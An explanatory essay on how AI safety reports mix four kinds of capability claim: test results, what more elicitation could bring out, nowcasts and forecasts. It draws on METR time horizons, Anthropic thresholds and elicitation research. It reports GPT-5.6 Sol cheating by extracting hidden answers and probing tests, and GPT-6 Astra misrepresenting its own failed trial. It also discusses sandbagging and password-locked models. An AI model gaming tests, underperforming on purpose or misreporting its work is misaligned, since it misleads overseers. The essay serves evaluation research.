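# Separating present-state measurement from projection in AI safety evaluations and reports

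## Four kinds of claim in an AI safety report

In an AI safety report, a developer, public body or outside evaluator describes what an AI system can do, what serious harm could follow, and what measures protect against that harm. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, with suitable software, carry out long tasks on their own. Some statements in these reports are measurements, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completed in a test last month. Others go beyond anything the testers measured, for instance that the model would not do much better with more help, that no rival system is ahead of it, or that the next generation will stay below some level of danger. These four kinds of claim rest on different evidence and go out of date at different speeds, but a single short sentence can contain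 all of them.

### Evaluations and the people who publish them

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers need these tests because training produces abilities that nobody listed beforehand, and people find them by trying the model. Dangerous abilities are harder to test because evaluators cannot let a model help build a real weapon. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workaround. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design harmless proxy tasks that require the same skills, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as withholding the release.

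Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company released in September 2026, reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about acquiring and designing a virus. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In other evaluations, people work with the model. In the card's expert red teaming, specialists try to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, then rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4.

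A system card comes out with each new model and describes that model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a risk report appears every three to six months and is accurate as of a coverage date, which is no more than 30 days before publication. A new model can come out between the two dates. The August 2026 report, for example, has a coverage date of 15 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another new model, Claude Opus 5, is dated 24 July. A risk report may discuss models released after its coverage date, but the policy commits Anthropic to completeness only up to that date.

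Outside evaluators run their own tests and check developers' reasoning. One of them, METR, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is about the argument, so the conclusion could still be true.

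### Capability thresholds

Test results matter because companies have tied decisions to them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The core of such a framework is usually a rule that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place.

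Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of catastrophic potential. The safeguards for CB-1 include filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on who gets an exemption, and protection against theft of the model's weights. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. At this threshold, Anthropic extends its protections to a wider range of uses.

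*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares five developers and finds that they differ considerably in how they define and test their thresholds. The frameworks have also changed over time. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on frameworks of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. So a finding that a model is below a threshold, which is a claim that the model *cannot* do something, can now have commercial and legal consequences.

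### Elicitation and scaffolds

A model's test results depend partly on elicitation, the tester's work of getting the model to show what it can do. Two simple techniques are asking the model to reason step by step, and collecting many answers and keeping the best. Testers can also give the model more computing time per answer, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Testers sometimes leave out even the simple techniques. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked both of them, though the company thought a substantial underestimate unlikely.

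Another part of elicitation is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models the same general-assistant tasks under three scaffolds. The simplest was a loop in which the model alternated between reasoning and using a tool. Another made the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, so the structure of the scaffold may not account for the whole difference.

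Safety training can also distort a test, because a refusal counts as a failure in the score. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse in several of the company's weapons tests, so it took some of the scores from an earlier version without safety training.

### Four readings of "the model cannot do X"

Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". Put more loosely, the model cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist. A claim worded like that can mean any of the following.

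| Kind of claim | What "the model cannot do X" then means |
|---|---|
| Observed performance | This version failed at these tasks, with this setup, on this date. |
| Elicitable capability | This model would still fail if someone put a stated amount of further elicitation into it. |
| Nowcast | Nothing that exists today can do X, unreleased models included. |
| Projection or forecast | No model of the coming months will do X. |

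**Observed performance.** The evidence for this claim is the record of the test: the model version, tasks, scaffold, number of attempts, scoring and date. Only a fault in that record refutes the claim, such as a broken scoring rule or a refusal that the testers mistook for inability. If another team gets the same model to succeed a month later, the original statement remains true but may no longer be very useful. In Anthropic's red teaming, no expert rated Mythos 5.1 at the level of a world-leading specialist. Two of the chemists rated it equal to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it a 0, which shows how much such a result depends on who tests the model.

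Many publications do not give enough detail to support even this modest claim. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the tests were run. Among full texts on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on.

**Elicitable capability.** This kind of claim is about what the model would do under better conditions than those of the test. The evidence comes from serious attempts to make the model succeed, using several scaffolds, fine-tuning, and a version without safety training. The people making these attempts need at least the skill and tools of the users who cause concern. The evidence is stronger if scores stop rising as effort increases. If the claim is that the model can't do a task, one success within the stated effort refutes it.

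Later tests sometimes refute a claim that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. They conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper one. They seem right that tests can't show that no method would bring out an ability. A claim limited to certain methods or users is easier to support. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators who are better than the likely attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities can, in principle, say something about what those attackers will manage. They don't think this works for a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities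 that its testers never found or deliberately do badly in the test.

Anthropic's CB-2 finding belongs here, because the threshold refers to what a well-resourced team could accomplish with the model. In testing, Anthropic saw weaknesses that included poor strategic judgement, few new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It infers from these that the model would fall short of the threshold if such a team used it. Despite this finding, which it holds "with some uncertainty", Anthropic restricted access to the model's more dangerous biology skills.

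**Nowcast.** The sentence now covers every model in existence. Supporting it directly would require results for every developer's best systems, including those that only its own staff can use. A single capable model at any developer refutes it, and the public might not hear of that model for months. In August 2026, tests of every public model would have missed two relevant systems. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that month on an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be stronger than the company's best released one. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. The other system was OpenAI's Astra, whose release the company was slowing because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

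Published reports close only part of this gap. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to include an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Outsiders therefore have to nowcast, or estimate the present from partial and late data.

**Projection or forecast.** Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. *Declare and Justify* is an early statement of what follows from this: evaluators can interact with existing models, whereas the capabilities of future ones "can only be inferred". Barnett and Thiergart draw up a separate list of assumptions for each case. For an existing model there are three: that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are good stand-ins, and that elicitation was adequate. For future models the list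 has seven entries. Three are the old ones in a harder form, and the other four are new:

- Some milder "precursor" ability must come before the dangerous one.
- The gap between the two must be wide enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time.
- Evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, from computing power to data quality.
- Their forecasts from all this must be accurate.

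Barnett and Thiergart thought the tracking was feasible, at least if developers report honestly. They thought no one could justify the rest in 2024. For instance, a precursor and the dangerous ability might appear at the same time because the same improvement produces both.

Support for a claim about the coming months has to come from trends, from knowledge of what is going into the next models, and from the forecaster's past record. A forecast that no model will do X before a stated date is refuted if a model does X before then. A projection is harder to refute because it holds only under its assumptions. If it assumes that computing power will grow at the current rate and growth then speeds up, the projection no longer applies, but that doesn't make it wrong. A claim about "the near future" with no date is almost impossible to refute.

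### How one claim turns into another

The four claims can be ordered from strongest to weakest, with each implying the next. If no model will be able to do X in the next six months, then no model can do it today, since today's models will still be around. If no model can do it today, then this one cannot, even with more elicitation, and it will therefore fail any sound test. The reverse implications do not hold. If a model fails a test but later succeeds within the stated effort, the success refutes the claims about elicitable capability, the present and the coming months, though the record of the earlier failure remains true. A failure establishes only the claim about observed performance, but it is some evidence for the other three, and a hundred serious attempts that all fail are stronger evidence than one.

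People move from narrow claims to broader ones without noticing. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts in their audit state conclusions about "AI" as a category, although the papers tested particular models. They give an invented example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, on clinical diagnosis without tools, web search or a reasoning mode. The researchers conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails". A doctor who reads the headline in 2026 takes it as a statement about the systems then on the market. Those systems might fail too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, and they note that a conclusion isn't necessarily false because the model tested was behind the frontier.

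### What a decision-maker needs to know

Which claim matters depends on the decision. A hospital buying one model in a fixed setup can rely largely on observed performance, provided the test resembled its own work. A developer about to release a model has to consider elicitable capability, because users will keep trying new scaffolds for as long as the model is available. If the developer publishes the weights, users can also fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. For a security agency worried about what a hostile state can do this year, the best model anyone has may matter more than any product on sale. A legislature whose law takes effect in a year needs a forecast.

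People who treat a model's failed test as a forecast will prepare too late, and those who treat a forecast as a test result may impose burdensome restrictions on a model that lacks the ability in question. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that nobody infer anything beyond the specific tests if developers fail to do so. This rule has much to recommend it for safety arguments, but it is too strict for decisions in general, because a government or company that declines to infer anything about next year is still making a choice about next year. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

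## What a test result says about the model tested

A test score is firm evidence about a model as long as it is reported with the conditions of the test. A complete claim about observed performance names six things: the model version, the tasks, the date, the scaffold, the token budget and the grading rule. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the token budget limits how much the model may read and write, including its reasoning, before it has to stop. If any of the six changes, the result is a new claim, which needs its own test.

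### Six conditions of a score

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the tasks chosen. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on the paper's 206 tasks from 11 fields but did badly in software engineering.

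The token budget matters because many models do better when they can reason for longer. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. To get that score, it generated 275 million tokens, almost four times the median for competing systems, and took an average of 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). A user who stops it after five minutes should not expect the same score. Some developers now report score and time together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect of the scaffold can be just as large, as Starace's 28-point spread for a single model showed.

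A model's name doesn't always identify the version tested. The original GPT-3 was no longer available when METR, an outside evaluator, ran the tests for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), so METR used a later model that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and plotted its score at the original's release date. A score also depends on the grading rule. Some of the tasks give partial credit, which METR converted to pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. On the hardest tasks, this usually turned partial progress into a zero, so a model that scored zero may still have completed part of the task.

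The date of the test also matters, because companies update the systems behind a product name and test questions leak into training data. METR keeps most of its tasks private to avoid such leaks. The publication date is a poor substitute for the test date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns of sometimes significant gaps between starting a measurement and publishing it.

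### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% means little to someone who has not seen the tasks. Kwa and colleagues proposed a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

METR began with the time each task takes a person. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of around 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Its researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

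Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times in the original study and six in METR's current practice. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

The third step was to fit a curve to these results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The fit estimates the two unknowns, *h* and β. When a task's length equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply that chance falls each time the task length doubles. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so the expression inside σ equals ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings below *h*.

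Suppose an invented model attempts 40 tasks once each, ten at each of four lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and β of about 0.76. The 80% horizon is 1.39/0.76 = 1.83 doublings below two hours, or about 34 minutes. A gap of this size between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

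Last, METR calculates the margin of error with a bootstrap. METR draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the curve, 10,000 times over. The middle 95% of the resulting estimates form the interval. METR draws at three levels (families of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs) because a model that solves one crossword task will probably solve the next. For the invented model, a rough calculation that treats all 40 tasks as unrelated gives an interval of about one to four hours.

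### What a time horizon leaves out

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success can also vary widely between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

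This mixture makes it hard to tell from the curve why success falls with task length. An agent might run a steady risk of failing in each minute of work, or longer tasks might more often include something the model cannot do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that results from a range of different tasks can't separate these explanations.

METR's interval also leaves out error in the human times, because the analysis treats each one as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in these times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend across models was much less sensitive, with doubling times that changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

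Time horizon is an uneven unit of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can still be used to rank models, but a model with twice the horizon isn't twice as capable in any general sense.

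### What a run of failures shows

Safety claims often rest on a model that tried a dangerous task many times and never succeeded. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 0 successes in 30 attempts, the bound is about 10%, and it takes about 300 straight failures to lower it to 1%.

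A 10% success rate is a high upper bound for a dangerous ability. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 times in a row, yet an attacker who made 50 attempts with it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. METR usually runs each task six times, and six failures on a single task are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%.

These bounds are too low if the attempts resemble one another. Thirty failures might come from five tasks with six runs each, and GPT-5's results show that runs on the same task often have the same outcome. If they always did, the 30 runs would contain only as much information as five, and the upper bound would be 45%. A report that gives "0 of 30" should also give the number of distinct tasks. The bound also applies only to the setup the testers used.

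The same arithmetic applies to reliability. Showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes, which helps explain why METR does not publish a 99% horizon. METR says that measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that cheated

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

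The result depends heavily on how METR grades these attempts. The same would be true of the invented example if six of its 20 failures, two at four hours and four at 16 hours, were cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50% horizon | 95% interval | Invented model: 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.5 hours |
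| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | 8.6 hours |

The first row follows METR's standard method, but an attempt in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure mixes ability with willingness to follow the rules, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, though finding the exploit took some skill. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the upper limit in that case is more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

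METR can still report a good deal about Sol from this test. It can state how the model cheated, on which tasks and with which prompts, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions influences how often models cheat. All three figures are also usable if each is reported with its grading rule. The low end of the strict result is probably the most reliable, because it is based on tasks that Sol appears to have solved without cheating. It would be too high only if METR had missed some cheating, or if chance or errors in the human times had raised it.

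However, a low end is of little use to anyone who needs to know that the model is *not* too capable. METR did conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores are measurements of Sol, though they came from its developer. The trend is evidence about earlier models. It makes a sudden jump unlikely, but it can't show whether Sol is an exception, and catching exceptions is the main reason to test each new model. METR's conclusion was reasonable, and Epoch's index later put Sol at 162, two points below Fable 5.1. But it was a judgement from indirect evidence, so it would be wrong for a summary to say that METR's test measured Sol's limits.

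OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR writes that it changed no conclusions because of this review, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these scores as the limit of what the tests can measure. They support the claim that Astra is at least this good. If its successor also gets 100% on ExploitBench, the two models may be equally capable or differ greatly, and a chart of the scores will look as if progress had stopped.

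Time horizons have no maximum score, but they have the same problem. Estimating the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it, including a fair number that the model fails. If a model passed every task in the suite, the fit would keep improving as *h* increased, and there would be no finite estimate. Estimates become imprecise well before a model passes everything. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

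METR responded with a new round of evaluations on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on skills that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Rapid growth continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the length at which the old suite became unreliable. The longer tasks let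 METR measure these models again, but the human times are estimates, and errors in them directly affect the measured time horizon.

The open-ended tasks gave a different result. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The reports do not explain how a design can be above the bar and still not be useful, but METR may apply a stricter test to work it would adopt. Verbal grades like these can show that models have improved, but no one can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard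 to establish.

### From benchmarks to real work

Most benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have an answer that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as scarce resources or a need for real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points below what the task's length would predict. METR also gave some of its own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at two hours would take a capable newcomer that long, but an experienced employee might finish it in minutes.

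Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, tasks that its staff normally do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

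That figure is the share of items on a checklist for employees' work that the models' output satisfied. Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over, while work scoring 65% would go back for revision or be rejected. The items a model misses may also be the difficult ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

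A top place on the index and a failing grade on Epoch's work are both observed performance, and they are consistent because the tasks and grading rules differ. The index compares models with one another rather than with an employee, so the leader can still fall short of what an employer needs. Hong and colleagues give two more reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are at work: benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with a particular benchmark in mind. Epoch is a single research organisation, though, and another employer might have lower standards or tasks that suit the models better. Epoch's rounds also need careful comparison over time, because it dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, and removing tasks that models have mastered makes the average harder to raise.

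Other evidence points to a gap between performance on benchmarks and at work, but its size is uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at 80% reliability, benchmarks imply time horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the benchmark figures, Naam used horizons inferred from Epoch's index rather than measured directly on the same models. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for reasons unrelated to the model, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so the direction of the gap is much better supported than the factor of 33.

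Weak results on real work give only limited reassurance about misuse. Epoch's standard is whether it could hand a task over to the model completely, and by that standard 65% is a failure. As Hong and colleagues note, the same output can still help someone who can check it and fix the mistakes. That is enough help for a skilled attacker who uses a model as an assistant.

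## What an existing model could do with more effort

An attacker can use a different setup from the testers' and may put much more work into elicitation. Elicitable capability is what an existing model could do with a stated amount of further elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between that and the model's observed performance.

A claim about what a model could do with more effort has to state how much effort, because with unlimited further training anyone could turn a weak model into a strong one. Let S(*e*) be the best score anyone could get from the model using at most effort *e*. S(*e*) never falls as *e* rises, because someone allowed more effort can always use less. If testers used effort *e*₀ and the model scored *s*, then, chance aside, S(*e*) is at least *s* whenever *e* is at least *e*₀. The elicitation gap at effort *e* is S(*e*) − *s*. The test sets no upper limit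 on S(*e*), so the gap could be zero or very large.

Computing power is only part of the effort. A hobbyist and a well-funded team might each fine-tune a model with $1,000 of computing, but the team might first have spent a million dollars on its training data. A useful statement of effort therefore also covers working time, skill and access to the weights (the numbers that training produces).

### Is elicitable capability a fact about the present?

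A claim about elicitable capability is a claim about the present, even if nobody has observed the result. In the same way, an engineer can truthfully say that a bridge would hold a 40-tonne lorry when no such lorry has ever crossed it. Suppose someone claims that $10,000 of computing and the methods published by 1 May 2026 would be enough to get a certain model to find a certain type of software flaw. That claim is already true or false, whether or not anyone has tried.

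A claim that users *will* get the model to find such flaws within a year is a projection. It depends on how many people try, what access they have and what methods researchers invent. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, users can get more out of the same weights for $10,000. So a claim about elicitable capability needs a date for the methods as well as an amount of effort.

Philosophers often say that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. The same idea works for language models if trying requires less than it does for a person. A model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and set of tools, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. For example, a model that reports a flaw in some code counts as trying if it stops reporting the flaw after someone repairs it, but still reports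 it after someone renames the variables, because its output then depends on the flaw. If the model reports a flaw in every program, a correct report is a coincidence. Memorised answers fail a similar check, because they don't help with new questions.

On this account, a refusal does not show inability, because safety training mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task and has much less effect on how well it does when it tries. The account also distinguishes a model's ability from the conditions that bring it out.

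If testers put the same weights into a new scaffold, only the conditions change. GPT-4 Turbo therefore already had the ability to exploit the additional software flaws it exploited with the new scaffold, and the first result underestimated that ability. The case is less clear if the scaffold does much of the work itself, for instance by running a separate program that finds flaws, because the ability then belongs to the combined system. An attacker has no reason to care about this difference, so safety tests should include the tools that an attacker could add.

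Giving a model ten times the computing time also leaves its weights unchanged. The gain may come partly from longer reasoning and partly from extra attempts. Extra attempts help more when the user can recognise a success. Someone breaking into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked, but someone with ten designs for a new compound may need a laboratory to find out which, if any, is right.

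Fine-tuning by outsiders is harder to classify because it changes the weights. Strictly speaking, it produces a new model, whose successes are not the original's. But what a model can do after a little fine-tuning is still indirect evidence about the original. A few examples may be enough to stop a model refusing chemistry questions, but they can't have taught it chemistry. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require training. For a developer that publishes its weights, this distinction matters less than how much the fine-tuning costs, because outsiders will use whatever they can afford. Elicitable capability should therefore include what the model can do after any fine-tuning within the stated budget.

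The philosophical account is unsuitable for risk assessment on its own because it requires only that suitable conditions exist, so one effective prompt among a billion would satisfy it. A stated budget corrects this, because the budget has to cover the search for the prompt. But once somebody publishes the prompt, the next user doesn't have to search for it.

### From "we could not" to "users will not"

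Developers often reason from "we failed to get the model to do this" to "users will not get it to do this". Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

- The model failed the test tasks.
- The test tasks are no harder than the dangerous task they stand in for.
- The model failed because it lacked the ability, and not because it refused, underperformed on purpose or had bad luck.
- The testers' elicitation was at least as effective as any user's.
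- No user will do better later, for as long as anyone has access to the model.

Only the first of these is a test result. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can establish an upper bound on capability, which in effect means that no one can establish the others.

A model's failure on a test task is reassuring if the task is easier than the real one, but may mean little if the task is harder or more restricted. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real settings may allow approaches that the testers never tried. They also say that a model with partial skill in each component of a dangerous task might narrowly fail every component test, yet learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

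A model may perform poorly on a task because it lacks the ability or because it is unwilling to use it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer might rule it out. The developer can start with a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to follow instructions even when they are harmful. This training should remove an aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion will also appear during training, where the developer can correct it. It may not remove sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks.

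To counter sandbagging, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks themselves. Redwood Research imagines ten such tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on a task about collusion, and that task is in the test set, the training won't correct it. Training also needs someone who can recognise or demonstrate good performance, which is difficult for abilities that exceed human ones or strategies that no person would think of.

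Experiments with password-locked models test how well elicitation recovers hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) explains the idea, which comes from a project led by researchers at Redwood. The researchers train a model to show its normal ability when the prompt contains a password and to hide it otherwise. They measure the model's true ability with the password, then check how much of it an elicitation method recovers without one.

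*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used models of this kind to compare elicitation methods. Fine-tuning worked best, while showing the model a few worked examples or writing the start of its answer worked moderately well. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, was not effective. If these results carry over to other models, an outside evaluator who can only write prompts has weaker grounds for concluding that a model lacks a capability than a developer who can fine-tune it.

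They may not carry over. Redwood Research notes that developers built these models to underperform, and a model that came to sandbag during ordinary training might do so by another mechanism. The experiments can also show only whether a method recovers a known level of ability, so they cannot reveal an ability that nobody has seen the model use.

**Testers and users.** Comparing testers with users mainly means comparing their labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model and probably be more skilled individually. Developers also have advantages over outsiders, such as access to versions without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle, but in 2024 they considered it extremely likely that evaluations would overlook important threats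 or elicit too little of a model's capability. They doubt that testers can match a state, whose abilities are partly secret. A state might not bother with a model weaker than its own experts, but it could find even a mediocre one useful for automating attacks on a large scale.

Tests often give people much less time than an attacker would have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio, 2.53, was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the later, more capable Opus 4.6, so the figures are at best a rough lower bound for that model. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to both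 models, so the figures mattered little, but they would have been poor evidence for leaving the safeguards out.

Users may have years to work with a model that testers usually had for only days or weeks. METR apparently had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 in 2024. It could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities, partly because small changes to the scaffold raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

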